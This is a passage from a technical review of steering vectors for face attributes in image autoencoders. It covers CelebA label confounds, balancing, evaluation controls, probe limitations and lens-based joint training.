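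Let $\Delta l_i$ be the change in the logit of attribute $i$, $\sigma(l_i)$ the standard deviation of that logit over a large set of images, and $k$ the number of attributes other than the target $t$. Then

$$\text{mean-AD} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \neq t}\frac{|\Delta l_i|}{\sigma(l_i)}\right], \qquad \text{max-AD} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{i \neq t}\frac{|\Delta l_i|}{\sigma(l_i)}\right]$$

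The published formula omits the absolute-value bars, but without them a gain in one attribute could cancel a loss in another. If a smile edit moves the glasses logit by 0.1 standard deviations and the age logit by 0.5, the mean absolute change is 0.3 and the maximum is 0.5. The maximum shows a single large side effect more clearly when the others are small.

These values are hard to compare unless every method changes the target by the same amount. *An Image is Worth More Than a Thousand Words* (2021) compared several face editors and found that one had misleadingly low dependency scores because it mostly added artifacts without changing the intended attribute. To make the changes equal, *StyleSpace Analysis* searches for the edit strength that moves each image's target logit by a fixed amount, between 0.25 and 1 standard deviation of that logit. It also measures how much the classifiers'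 scores vary without an edit, using a group of images in which only fine texture changes.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Gradient-based Multi-directional Controls in GANs*, adapt this protocol, and their supplement for the ECCV 2022 computer-vision conference gives the full procedure:

1. Generate 500,000 faces and score them for age, gender, smile and glasses with classifiers trained on CelebA.
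2. Select 3,000 faces whose logits lie near the classifiers' boundaries, and draw one of the four attributes at random as each face's target.
3. Move the code until the target logit has changed by 1.1 times its initial size, to within 0.05 standard deviations. A logit of $-2$ should end near $+0.2$, just across the boundary. The search stops after at most 20 steps.
4. Group the edited images by the change in the target logit, in intervals of 0.1 standard deviations for smile and gender and 0.2 for age and glasses. Discard groups with fewer than 10 images.
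5. Compute the mean dependency within each group, and compare methods that changed the target equally.

Chen and colleagues also report a strict accuracy, which counts an edit as correct only if the target label changes and the other three don't. One method based on boundary normals had a strict accuracy of 90 per cent for smile edits but only 59 per cent for glasses edits.

Matching gives every face its own $\alpha$, so it tests whether $v$ points in a good direction but not whether one strength suits every face. It therefore helps to also report the flip rate at a single fixed $\alpha$. *StyleSpace Analysis* also drops faces for which the search finds no suitable strength, so the remaining faces may be easier to edit.

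Dependency scores cover only attributes that have classifiers. Chen and colleagues note that their scores don't detect a changed identity or an unnatural face. *CASL* checks every other labelled attribute in a version of CelebA with 40 labels, which catches more side effects, but some of those attributes should change along with the target. A broad smile raises the cheeks and often opens the mouth, so a vector that left "high cheekbones" untouched would probably produce an odd smile. Listing the expected changes before the test prevents evaluators from explaining away unwanted ones afterwards.

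### Controls

Adding almost any large vector to a latent code changes the decoded image, and some vectors will change a classifier's output by accident. The simplest control is a random vector of the same length. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) draws five vectors of Gaussian noise, scales each to the length of the steering vector, and applies them to the same inputs. *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026) steered models that look for pneumonia in chest X-rays and found that 20 random vectors often changed a model's score about as much as the steering vector did.

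A steering vector can easily beat random vectors, however. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any given direction and may barely change the decoder's output. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) therefore argue that vectors of equal length don't necessarily have equally strong effects. They scale each vector until it disturbs a language model's output on unrelated prompts by the same amount. For faces, the equivalent would be to match the average LPIPS change across the whole image.

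A stricter control is to shuffle the labels "smiling" and "not smiling", recompute the vector in the same way, and scale it to the original vector's length. Without scaling, the new vector would do almost nothing, because two random halves of a collection have nearly equal averages. If the vector from shuffled labels works as well as the real one, the labels contributed little.

Shuffling doesn't always remove the attribute. Luo and colleagues built 320 vectors for a language model by randomly swapping the two labels within each pair of examples. A quarter of them had a cosine above 0.5 with the real vector, and four, all with cosines above 0.8, had a larger effect than the real vector. If the differences within pairs mostly lie along one line, averaging them with random signs gives another vector along that line. Using more pairs shortens the average but doesn't solve this, because scaling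 restores the length. If a shuffled vector works, its direction should therefore be compared with the real vector's.

A sweep over $\alpha$ shows whether the smile grows steadily and how much other attributes change with it. *Surrogate Gradient Field for Latent Space Manipulation* (2021) raises the strength step by step and plots the share of successful edits against the share of other attributes left unchanged. One method is clearly better than another if its curve is higher everywhere. The sweep should include $\alpha = 0$ and negative values, and stop before the faces look unreal, because classifiers give unpredictable scores on such images.

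The test faces should belong to people whose photographs were not used to train the autoencoder or compute the vector. CelebA has about 20 photographs per person, so splitting it by image puts the same people in the training and test sets. The strength $\alpha$ should also be chosen on a separate set of people, because choosing it on the test faces would favour whichever value happened to suit them.

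Example pictures are the weakest evidence, because an edit that works on one face in five still yields 200 good examples from 1,000 attempts. Choosing the faces before editing them and showing the worst results beside typical ones make the pictures more informative.

### What a probe shows, and what an edit adds

Training a linear probe is not a safe substitute for these checks. Even if a linear classifier predicts "smiling" accurately from the codes, they may not contain a smile direction that could be added to produce a smile. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) prove that a sufficiently large set of random features allows a linear readout of any reasonably smooth property of the input, even though nothing has been learned. In a simulation with two hidden factors, an untrained network with about 100 features allowed a nearly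 perfect readout.

They then compared DINOv3, a pretrained image encoder, with copies of the same network whose weights were still random. The table gives the probe's $R^2$, the share of variance in the factors that it predicts:

| Images | Factors | Pretrained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVG-World (drawn scenes) | positions of people and animals | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| 3D Shapes (simple rendered objects) | size, colour, angle and similar | 0.96 | 0.96 |
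| CelebA (photographs) | 40 face attributes | 0.39 | 0.07 |

On simple images, a good probe score may be weak evidence that the encoder learned something in training. It is better evidence on CelebA, where the random encoder does badly. The random encoder's low score there may be partly due to the probes' fixed penalty on large weights. The same penalty on SVG-World cut the random encoder's score from 0.66 to 0.33.

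Kutluozen and colleagues propose three further tests. The first reverses the probe and measures how much of the codes' variance the known factors can predict. The second checks whether the directions of greatest variance follow those factors, and the third checks whether a probe trained on one visual style works on another. On CelebA, the 40 attributes linearly predicted 17 per cent of the variance in the pretrained encoder's codes and 7 per cent in the random encoder's. Low scores rule out a representation dominated by the chosen factors. High scores don't establish one, because on 3D Shapes the random encoder scored 0.67 on the reversed probe and the pretrained one 0.11, apparently because a few simple factors explain most of the variation in the pixels.

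None of these tests edits anything. A probe's result depends only on the encoder, while an edit's result also depends on how the decoder uses the changed code. Suppose the first entry of a code is $+1$ for a smile and $-1$ otherwise, and the decoder uses it to draw the mouth. A second entry holds the same information as $+0.01$ or $-0.01$, but the decoder doesn't use it. A probe can multiply the second entry by 100 and detect the smile perfectly, but changing that entry doesn't change the mouth.

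Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, found this problem in the language model Llama-2-7B. They fitted probes for people's birth years to its activations, then replaced one person's value along the probe's direction with another's and checked whether the predicted decade changed to match. With an ordinary least-squares probe, the error was 13.7, the same as with no edit. A probe with a penalty on large weights read the year less accurately, but editing along its direction cut the error to 7.1.

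The ordinary probe fails because it weights each principal direction by that direction's covariance with the target divided by its variance, so a direction with very little variance can get a very large weight. The penalty limits these weights. As the penalty grows, the probe's direction approaches that of the covariance alone, which for a yes-or-no attribute is the direction of the mean-difference vector. This is another reason to compare the two class averages before relying on a boundary normal.

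A penalty doesn't guarantee a usable direction. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that, in one model that handles both images and text, probe accuracy was at least 99.9 per cent at every layer, yet edits along either one direction or sixteen had no selective effect.

An edit that adds a smile may not show how the encoder represents smiles. The vector might move codes to a region that no real smiling face occupies, but where the decoder still draws a smile. The edit would then show only what the decoder can do. Comparing where the edited codes and the codes of real smiling faces lie can show whether this has happened.

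## A smile vector from the difference of two averages

Comparing two class averages was also the first method for finding attribute vectors in an autoencoder. Larsen and colleagues encoded every CelebA image with their trained network and computed a mean-difference vector for each attribute from the labels. If $y_i$ is 1 for an image with the attribute and 0 for one without, and $N_+$ and $N_-$ count the two kinds, the vector is

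$$v = \frac{1}{N_+}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1} z_i \;-\; \frac{1}{N_-}\sum_{i:\,y_i=0} z_i$$

No step after the encoding involves any training, so one set of codes yields a vector for each of CelebA's 40 attributes.

Xianxu Hou and colleagues used the same method with much smaller samples. *Deep Feature Consistent Variational Autoencoder* averaged 1,000 random images per class, and *Improving Variational Autoencoder with Deep Feature Consistent and Generative Adversarial Training* averaged 2,000. Each entry of a VAE's code has a standard deviation of about 1 across images, so with 1,000 images per class the random error in each entry of the vector is about $\sqrt{2/1000} \approx 0.045$. Over the 100 entries of their codes, the total error has a length of about 0.45, compared with about 0.32 for 2,000 images per class and 0.04 for the whole collection. These errors are all small relative to a typical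 code, which has a length of about 10, but the largest could matter for a subtle attribute whose two averages lie close together.

Both groups also changed how the autoencoder measures the resemblance between an image and its reconstruction. Shifting a picture by one pixel can produce a large squared error, although a person would hardly notice the shift. Larsen and colleagues therefore compared the activations that the two images produce in the GAN's discriminator, and Hou and colleagues used activations in VGGNet, a network trained to recognise objects. A model trained using VGGNet's early layers produced clear eyes and teeth and kept the original colours, while one trained using later layers produced better hair but sometimes changed its colour. Hou and colleagues made their 2016 smile edits with the early-layer model.

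### What the pictures showed

In Larsen and colleagues' example images, the vectors clearly added features such as eyeglasses and bangs, though the results were imperfect. Hou and colleagues added eyeglasses to a man and a woman in their first paper. In their second, they showed smooth changes for six attributes: bald, black hair, eyeglasses, male, smiling and moustache. They report in both papers that a stronger smile left the other attributes unchanged. The evidence is a few rows of faces judged by eye, with no measure of how often the edit changed the intended attribute or how well it preserved the person's identity.

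The recipe also works on fonts. The 2017 essay *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* describes a typeface design tool built on a VAE that compresses each font into 40 numbers. Subtracting the average code of some non-bold fonts from that of some bold ones gives a "bolding vector". Adding this vector to a capital A moved the crossbar down and thickened the inner strokes more slowly than the outer ones, as professional designers do. Simply thickening every stroke would soon fill the enclosed space at the top. At high strengths, the edges became rough and the serifs began to disappear.

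The essay also questions the method. Designers embolden serif and sans-serif fonts differently, so there is no obvious reason why one vector should suit both, and the essay predicts that attribute vectors will not last. But they are still used in language models, and in 2025 Im and Li found that the mean difference was the best of the vectors they compared.

### Why removing a smile made faces look male

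White noticed a side effect in the online service that added and removed smiles. Subtracting the smile vector removed the smile, but it also made the face look more male. The cause is visible in White's count of the CelebA labels:

| Share of all images | Smiling | Not smiling | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 17% | 25% | 42% |
| Not male | 31% | 27% | 58% |
| Everyone | 48% | 52% | 100% |

The figures quoted earlier from White's text, that 42 per cent of the men and 58 per cent of the others smile, are actually the shares of all images labelled male and not male. Calculated from the cells, the shares who smile are 17/42, or 40 per cent, for the men and 31/58, or 53 per cent, for the others. The men still smile less often, but the gap is smaller than the text suggests.

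The effect on the smile vector depends on how many people in each smile class are male. Among the smiling faces the share is 17/48, or 35 per cent, and among the rest it is 25/52, or 48 per cent. Suppose that smiling and being male each shift the code by a fixed amount:

$$z = c + s\,u_{\text{smile}} + m\,u_{\text{male}} + r$$

Here $s$ and $m$ are 1 or 0 according to the two labels, $c$ is a constant, and the remainder $r$ averages to zero in each of the four groups. The two class averages are then

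$$\mu_{\text{smiling}} = c + u_{\text{smile}} + 0.354\,u_{\text{male}}, \qquad \mu_{\text{not smiling}} = c + 0.481\,u_{\text{male}},$$

and their difference is

$$v = u_{\text{smile}} - 0.127\,u_{\text{male}}.$$

Subtracting $v$ removes the smile and adds about 13 per cent of the change from "not male" to "male". At a strength of $-2$, it adds a quarter of that change. Adding $v$ adds a smile and makes the face look more feminine.

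The same calculation applies to any pair of attributes. The vector for one attribute includes a share of the other's vector, equal to the difference in how common the other attribute is between faces with the first and faces without it. Larsen and colleagues warned that their method would have problems with strongly correlated attributes such as heavy make-up and lipstick, and their pictures showed moustaches and male faces occurring together. Zhang, Bieri and Günther (2024) report in *Biased Binary Attribute Classifiers Ignore the Majority Classes* that 4.1 per cent of CelebA faces have a moustache and 41.9 per cent are male. If everyone with a moustache is male, 39 per cent of the people without one are also male. The moustache vector therefore includes 0.61 of the male vector, nearly five times the share in the smile vector.

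A result in *Deep Feature Consistent Variational Autoencoder* seems to conflict with White's finding. Hou and colleagues correlated the vectors for 13 attributes, including "male", and found the smile vector almost uncorrelated with most of the others. If the true directions for "smiling" and "male" were perpendicular and equally long, the label counts would give a correlation of about $-0.25$.

However, a correlation near zero doesn't rule out the side effect, because the true directions could themselves have a correlation of about 0.25 that cancels the one caused by the labels. Hou and colleagues also mapped 1,600 faces by the similarity of their codes, and smiling women formed a cluster, so smiling and gender were not independent in their latent space either.

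### Balancing the groups by replication

White solved the problem by repeating images until the groups were balanced, and then computing the averages. With the counts above, each smiling man counts 31/17, or about 1.8, times, and each non-smiling man 27/25, or about 1.1, times. Men then make up half of both classes, so the coefficient of $u_{\text{male}}$ is $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$. The autoencoder doesn't need retraining, because the repeated images only change the weights in two averages. Written out in terms of the four group averages, the balanced vector is

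$$v_{\text{bal}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu_{\text{smiling, male}} - \mu_{\text{not smiling, male}}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu_{\text{smiling, not male}} - \mu_{\text{not smiling, not male}}\right).$$

The balanced vector is the average of two smile vectors, one computed among men and one among everyone else. If the two differ greatly, smiling does not shift both groups' codes in the same way, and the additive model is wrong. In White's example, removing a smile with the balanced vector no longer made the face look more male.

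White also used balancing to separate smiling from an open mouth. Of the CelebA images, 36 per cent show a smile with an open mouth, 12 per cent a smile with a closed mouth, 12 per cent an open mouth without a smile, and 40 per cent neither. So 75 per cent of smiling faces have an open mouth, compared with 23 per cent of non-smiling faces, and the unbalanced smile vector includes 0.52 times the mouth-open vector.

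White attributes the link between smiling and gender to how the photographs were collected. Smiling people really do tend to open their mouths, however, so separating those two attributes is a choice made to control each one independently. After balancing, White produced a grid of faces in which the smile changes along one axis and the opening of the mouth along the other.

Replication relies on the labels, which contain many errors. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two people check samples of the labels and agree on the correct values. About 21 per cent of the faces labelled as having a closed mouth had an open one, while only 1.6 per cent of the "open" labels were wrong. If these errors are equally common among smiling and non-smiling faces, balancing still works, because both classes have the same true share of open mouths.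 If they are more common among smiling faces, the balanced vector will still open the mouth a little.

Label errors also shorten a vector, even if they are random. Wu and colleagues judged that 43 per cent of the faces labelled "bald" were not bald, and that 0.4 per cent of the faces without that label were bald. The difference between the two averages is then $0.566 - 0.004 = 0.56$ of the true change, so a full change would need a strength of about 1.8.

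Balancing is impossible when a group is empty. If no woman in the collection has a moustache, there is no image to repeat, although one can still compare men with and without moustaches. The number of groups also doubles with every attribute. Balancing smiles against ten other attributes would require 2,048 groups, many with few or no images. *Deep Imbalanced Learning for Face Recognition and Attribute Prediction* (2018) points out that resampling to balance one label also changes the balance of the others. Later work on a diffusion autoencoder removes correlated traits by projection instead.

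### A blur vector that needs no labels

The vector that White built from the "blurry" label sharpened images but also brightened them. Balancing could not fix this because CelebA has no label for brightness. The "blurry" label is also unreliable. Wu and colleagues compared the labels on 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces and scored each attribute from 0 (perfectly consistent) to 1 (random). "Blurry" scored 0.53, the worst of all 40 attributes. Some of the disagreement may be justified, because two copies of a photograph can differ in compression.

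White therefore made the blurry images artificially. A Gaussian filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, blurred a large set of training images, and the encoder processed both versions:

$$v_{\text{blur}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f(\text{blur}(x_i)) - f(x_i)\right]$$

White calls the result a synthetic attribute vector. Both sets contain the same people in the same light, so every other attribute is equally common in both, and all the unwanted terms in the additive model are zero. The filter also leaves the average brightness of a picture almost unchanged. Each image has an exact counterpart in the other set, so this is the paired case that Im and Li analysed.

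Subtracting this vector made White's reconstructions noticeably sharper without brightening them. The input photographs were already sharp, but the autoencoder blurs them. The subtraction moves each code past the codes of sharp images, away from those of blurred ones. White compared close-ups by eye, so it is unclear how much of the vector can be subtracted before new faults appear.

The method requires an automatic way to add the attribute to a photograph. Simple filters can blur, darken or tint a picture, but they can't make a person smile. An image-editing model could now produce smiling and non-smiling versions of the same face, but any other change it consistently made would also become part of the vector.

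### Reading smiles with the same vector

To compare vectors from different models numerically, White also turned each vector into a classifier and named the method AtDot. The dot product $v \cdot z$ gives each face a smile score, and a threshold divides the scores into "smiling" and "not smiling". AtDot uses the mean-difference vector as the normal vector $w$ of a flat boundary, so its accuracy indicates how well the two classes separate along that vector.

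AtDot classified smiling correctly on 87 per cent of faces in a VAE and 68 per cent in a GAN that had its own encoder. If the scores in each class follow Gaussians with equal spread and the threshold lies halfway between the means, the accuracy is $\Phi(d'/2)$, which gives a separation index $d'$ of about 2.3 for the VAE and 0.9 for the GAN. In the Gaussian model used earlier, adding the vector at strength 1 would move 74 per cent of the VAE's non-smiling codes across the boundary and 36 per cent of the GAN's.

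Even so, White's main example of a face changing along the smile vector comes from the GAN. One possible explanation is that its encoder places individual photographs imprecisely, and averaging thousands of codes cancels most of the errors. The GAN also scored lower than the VAE on "mouth open" (67 against 78 per cent) and "high cheekbones" (68 against 81), but nearly matched it on "male" (80 against 81), so it seems its encoder was particularly poor at encoding facial expressions.

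A good score doesn't show that a vector represents only the smile. According to White's label counts, a classifier that labelled faces as smiling whenever the mouth was open would be correct on $36 + 40 = 76$ per cent of the faces, well above the GAN's score. Balancing the vector could therefore lower its AtDot accuracy while reducing unwanted changes in the edited faces.

AtDot's average accuracy across all 40 attributes was 86 per cent with the VAE and 84 per cent with the GAN. These averages are high partly because most CelebA attributes are uncommon. In *Facial Attributes*, Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2018) tested a trivial classifier that ignores the image and always gives the more common answer for each attribute. Its average error was 19.96 per cent, so it was right about 80 per cent of the time. AtDot beat it by about 6 points with the VAE and 4 with the GAN.

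The advantage varies widely between attributes. The table sets White's results beside the accuracy of always giving the more common answer, calculated from the label frequencies that Zhang and colleagues list:

| Attribute | Share of faces | Always the common answer | AtDot, VAE | AtDot, GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 48.0% | 52% | 87% | 68% |
| Mouth open | 48.2% | 52% | 78% | 67% |
| Male | 41.9% | 58% | 81% | 80% |
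| Bangs | 15.2% | 85% | 90% | 90% |
| Necklace | 12.1% | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Eyeglasses | 6.5% | 94% | 95% | 94% |
| Bald | 2.3% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

The 98 per cent accuracy for "bald" is no better than what you would get by calling nobody bald, while the 87 per cent for "smiling" is 35 points better than guessing. Plain accuracy doesn't show whether a vector is good when the attribute is this rare. The eyeglasses vector visibly adds glasses although its score barely exceeds the baseline, so the "bald" vector may be useful too.

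Balanced accuracy solves this by giving the two classes equal weight. *Deep Imbalanced Learning for Face Recognition and Attribute Prediction* defines it as

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t_p}{N_p} + \frac{t_n}{N_n}\right),$$

where $N_p$ and $N_n$ count the faces with and without the attribute, and $t_p$ and $t_n$ count those that the classifier gets right. Calling nobody bald now scores 50 per cent. The difference is large even for networks trained with the labels. The one that accompanied CelebA has a plain accuracy of 98 per cent on "bald" in White's comparison, but a balanced accuracy of only 73 per cent, which means it missed about half of the bald people.

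The same problem affects the classifiers that researchers use to check edits. One classifier in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) was right about necklaces in 85 per cent of CelebA's validation images, but always answering "no necklace" would have been right in 88 per cent. The classifier detected only 37 per cent of the necklaces.

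## A smile vector trained together with its autoencoder

Larsen et al. and White computed their vectors after the autoencoder had finished training, so the result depended on how training had happened to arrange the codes. *A Pattern Language for Machine Learning Tasks* (Rodatz, Fan et al., 2024) trains the vector and the autoencoder together. The encoder, the decoder, a smile classifier and the vector adapt to one another, and the loss includes terms that describe a good edit.

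Rodatz and colleagues, who work at the quantum-computing company Quantinuum and the University of Oxford, were mainly developing a graphical notation for loss functions. The notation leaves out the details of the networks and keeps only the equations that would hold if training succeeded perfectly. The smile edit is one of several demonstrations in their paper, which they published in revised form in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025.

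The equations for the edit come from database theory. When someone who sees only part of a database changes an entry, the program must update the full database without disturbing anything else. Computer scientists use the term "lens" for a pair of functions that does this.

### Five laws for reading and writing an attribute

The function $\text{get}(x)$ reads an attribute from an image $x$. The function $\text{put}(x, a)$ writes the value $a$ into the image and returns the edited image. For smiles, $a$ is either "smiling" or "not smiling". The two functions should obey five laws:

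| Law | Equation | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | $\text{get}(x) = a$, where $a$ is the label of $x$ | Reading a photograph gives its label. |
| PutGet | $\text{get}(\text{put}(x, a')) = a'$ | Reading an edited image gives the value just written. |
| GetPut | $\text{put}(x, \text{get}(x)) = x$ | Writing the value an image already has changes nothing. |
| Undo | $\text{put}(\text{put}(x, a'), \text{get}(x)) = x$ | Writing a new value and then the old one restores the image. |
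| PutPut | $\text{put}(\text{put}(x, a), a') = \text{put}(x, a')$ | After two writes, only the last one counts. |

Each law becomes a loss term that measures how far apart the two sides of its equation are. For GetPut, this is the distance between the rewritten image and the original. For PutGet, it is the cross-entropy, a standard penalty for classifiers, between the requested value and the value that $\text{get}$ returns. No term compares the newly smiling face with a real photograph of that person smiling, so the method doesn't need before-and-after pairs.

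GetPut and Undo closely resemble Monteiro and colleagues' composition and reversibility, and they have the same weakness. A function that always returned the original image would satisfy GetPut, Undo and PutPut, and would fail only PutGet.

For a yes-or-no attribute, PutPut follows from PutGet, GetPut and Undo. Take a solemn face and write two values in a row:

- If the first value is "not smiling", GetPut makes that write a null edit, so only the second one matters.
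- If the values are "smiling" and then "not smiling", Undo restores the original. Writing "not smiling" straight away would also have given the original, by GetPut.
- If both values are "smiling", the second write must change nothing. *How to prove equations using diagrams* (2026) derives this from PutGet and GetPut. Let $y = \text{put}(x, a)$ be the face after the first write. PutGet gives $\text{get}(y) = a$, so the second write is $\text{put}(y, a) = \text{put}(y, \text{get}(y))$, which equals $y$ by GetPut.

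The same argument works for a smiling face. When an attribute has three or more values, PutPut is stronger than Undo. PutPut requires that changing a red shape to green and then to blue give the same picture as changing it to blue directly, whereas Undo only covers the return to red.

### A put that adds a vector

The laws don't specify how $\text{put}$ works inside. For faces, Rodatz and colleagues used a linear version, which is an offset edit:

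$$\text{put}(x, a) = g(f(x) + v_a)$$

There are two steering vectors, $v_{\text{smile}}$ and $v_{\text{solemn}}$, one for each value that can be written. The choice between them depends only on the target value, not on the face or its current expression. The classifier is also linear and works on the latent code. With weights $w$ and a constant $b$, it computes a score and turns it into a probability of smiling:

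$$\ell(x) = w \cdot f(x) + b, \qquad p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\ell(x)}}$$

When the target is "smiling", PutGet requires the edited image to have a positive score after it is re-encoded. If re-encoding recovers roughly the shifted code, the edit raises the score by about $w \cdot v_{\text{smile}}$. Because every face receives the same vector, this increase must be large enough to make even the lowest-scoring solemn face's score positive.

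GetPut is harder to satisfy. Writing "smiling" to a face that already smiles must return it unchanged, even though the edit adds $v_{\text{smile}}$ to its code. A zero vector would satisfy GetPut but break PutGet, because writing "smiling" to a solemn face would also do nothing. Since $v_{\text{smile}}$ must be nonzero, the decoder must produce the same image from $z$ and $z + v_{\text{smile}}$ whenever $z$ is the code of a smiling face.

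The conflict would disappear if the edit subtracted the current value from the target. With both values written as numbers, adding $(a - \text{get}(x))\,v$ would not shift a face that already has the target value. But the shift would then depend on the face, so each target would no longer have a fixed vector.

A simple example shows that two fixed vectors can satisfy all the laws. Suppose one entry of the code, $s$, records the expression, and the encoder sets it to $+1$ for every smiling face and $-1$ for every solemn one. The decoder treats anything above $+1$ as $+1$ and anything below $-1$ as $-1$. Let $v_{\text{smile}}$ add 2 to this entry and $v_{\text{solemn}}$ subtract 2:

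| Original face | $s$ | After writing "smiling" | After writing "not smiling" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solemn | $-1$ | $+1$, drawn smiling | $-3$, drawn solemn |
| Smiling | $+1$ | $+3$, drawn smiling | $-1$, drawn solemn |

The smiling face at $+3$ looks exactly like the original at $+1$, so encoding the picture again gives $+1$. Re-encoding before the next edit removes the extra $2$, so a "not smiling" edit correctly brings the face to $-1$.

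In the real experiment, nothing switches the vector off for faces that already smile. The appendix lists GetPut as a loss term with weight 1, compared with 10 for reconstruction. The decoder must learn to ignore the extra shift, and will probably do so only approximately. Setting the attribute to "smiling" for a face that already smiles might still broaden the smile a little if preventing this would worsen reconstruction.

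Doubling the strength of a mean-difference vector should exaggerate the smile, whereas in the ideal case doubling the strength of the trained vector leaves the smile unchanged. Suppose a solemn face at $z$ has been edited to $z + v_{\text{smile}}$, and the encoder recovers that code from the picture. Writing "smiling" again would move the code to $z + 2v_{\text{smile}}$. Because the face is already smiling, GetPut requires the picture to stay the same.

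Unlike with an averaged vector, the decoder is also trained on the shifted codes. Every training step decodes them and penalises some of the errors. The penalties are more exact when the target value is the one the face already has, because the output should then match the original photograph. When the expression has to change, the loss evaluates the new picture only indirectly, using the smile measured in it and how well the original can be recovered from it.

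### The experiment on CelebA

Rodatz and colleagues trained this model on CelebA with the "smiling" labels. The encoder is a five-layer convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image. It compresses each photograph into 128 numbers. The whole model has 1,071,749 parameters, and only a few hundred of them are in the linear classifier and the two vectors.

Training ran for 100,000 steps of 64 images each, a total of 6.4 million images, or about 32 times the size of CelebA. TrivialAugment, an off-the-shelf augmentation method, randomly varied the training images. The loss compared images using squared error, absolute error with a weight of 0.2, and a term based on SSIM, which measures how similar the local patterns in two images are. Reconstruction had a weight of 10, and each of the five laws had a weight of 1.

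The weight of 10 on reconstruction indicates that it was a priority. Without good reconstruction, every edit would start from a poor copy of the original image, and GetPut and Undo would fail too. The weight doesn't mean that reconstruction contributed ten times as much to the loss as PutGet did, because image error and cross-entropy have different scales.

The paper's example pictures of edited faces show smiles that change continuously, although every training label was yes or no. The paper reports no flip rate, identity score or background error for these edits.

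The continuous smiles are a little surprising, because the five laws don't require them. The laws constrain only the results of writing "smiling" and "not smiling" in full, so a decoder that switched abruptly from a closed mouth to a grin halfway between the two classes would satisfy them all. The gradual change more likely comes from the decoder, since small changes in a code usually cause small changes in the image, and from the many half-smiles in the photographs.

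One way to request an intermediate smile is to blend the two vectors:

$$v(t) = (1 - t)\,v_{\text{solemn}} + t\,v_{\text{smile}}$$

In the example with $s = \pm 1$, this setting can give two faces different expressions at the same value of $t$. At $t = 0.5$ the two vectors cancel, so every face keeps its own expression. A solemn face stays solemn until $t = 0.5$, shows half a smile at $t = 0.75$ and a full one at $t = 1$. A face that already smiles reaches the half-smile at $t = 0.25$. A real decoder won't be perfectly flat outside the two classes, so the difference between faces may be smaller.

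Rodatz and colleagues also compared the jointly trained model with one in which they trained the autoencoder first and then fitted a linear classifier to its codes. For each model, they encoded validation images, measured where the codes lay along the classifier's weight vector $w$, and plotted the densities of the smiling and the solemn faces. Joint training separated the two classes more clearly.

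They rescaled the positions in each model so that all the codes together had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. This makes the comparison fairer, because a network can't appear to separate the classes better just by multiplying all its codes by ten. If two equally large classes have means at $-m$ and $+m$ on this scale, the spread within each class is $\sqrt{1 - m^2}$, and the separation index is

$$d' = \frac{2m}{\sqrt{1 - m^2}}.$$

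Means at $\pm 0.7$ would give a $d'$ of 2.0, and means at $\pm 0.9$ would give 4.1. The paper shows curves but doesn't report $d'$, so its result is hard to compare exactly with the $d'$ of about 2.3 implied by White's smile classifier.

Rodatz and colleagues measured the separation on validation images, so it isn't an artefact of fitting the boundary to the same codes used to measure it, as it could be in Braun's discriminant analysis.

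### Why joint training separates the classes

The Classify term alone is enough to push the classes apart. In joint training, its gradient reaches the encoder as well as the classifier. Let $y$ be 1 for a smiling face and 0 for a solemn one. The cross-entropy decreases fastest if the code moves in the direction

$$(y - p)\,w.$$

Training pushes the code of a smiling face along $w$, because $y - p$ is positive, and the code of a solemn face in the opposite direction, because $y - p$ is negative. The push weakens as the classifier becomes more confident, but it never reaches zero. If the autoencoder is trained first, the codes are fixed before the classifier is trained, so training the classifier can only adjust the boundary to separate the existing codes as well as possible.

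If a linear $\text{get}$ classified every face correctly, the classes would be linearly separable by definition. Training with this loss encourages that separation, so finding it doesn't reveal how autoencoders represent smiles. Rodatz and colleagues similarly describe the result as the "imposition of linear structure" on the latent space.

PutGet also discourages wide classes. Suppose the classifier gives a typical solemn face a 1 per cent probability of smiling, which corresponds to a score of $-4.6$. To reach 99 per cent, the edit must raise the score to $+4.6$, a shift of 9.2. The same shift takes a solemn face that starts at $-10$ only to $-0.8$, a probability of 31 per cent. Training can correct this by lengthening the vector or by moving the outlying code closer to the rest of its class, which makes the class narrower.

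The laws also exclude some arrangements where a vector works in only one direction. In the earlier example with ten alternating stripes, the vector that made every solemn face smile would also turn nearly every smiling face solemn. Used as a $\text{put}$ for "smiling", this vector would violate PutGet and GetPut on the faces that already smile. More generally, a solemn face's code cannot equal a smiling face's code plus $v_{\text{smile}}$, because the decoder would have to draw both a solemn and a smiling picture from the same code.

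The comparison doesn't show how much each of these effects contributed, because the joint model differed from the other one in two ways: its encoder learned from the labels, and it trained with the editing laws. Training an autoencoder jointly with only the classifier would distinguish the two effects. If that model separated the classes just as well, Classify would explain the whole result.

The experiment also doesn't show whether better separation causes better steering, a question left open by the correlations in language models. Rodatz and colleagues changed the separation deliberately, and the jointly trained vector produced convincing example pictures. But joint training also changed the decoder and the vector, and the published comparison of the two models covers their codes but not the quality of their edits. A useful next step would be to compute a mean-difference vector in each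 autoencoder and compare the flip rates at equal loss of identity.

The separated codes also aren't evidence about ordinary autoencoders, whose encoders never see a smile label. The codes separate less clearly in the autoencoder that was trained first, which suggests that reconstruction alone doesn't produce such a clean division. A smile vector evidently doesn't need that division to be usable, since averaged vectors work in autoencoders trained without these laws.

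### What the laws leave open

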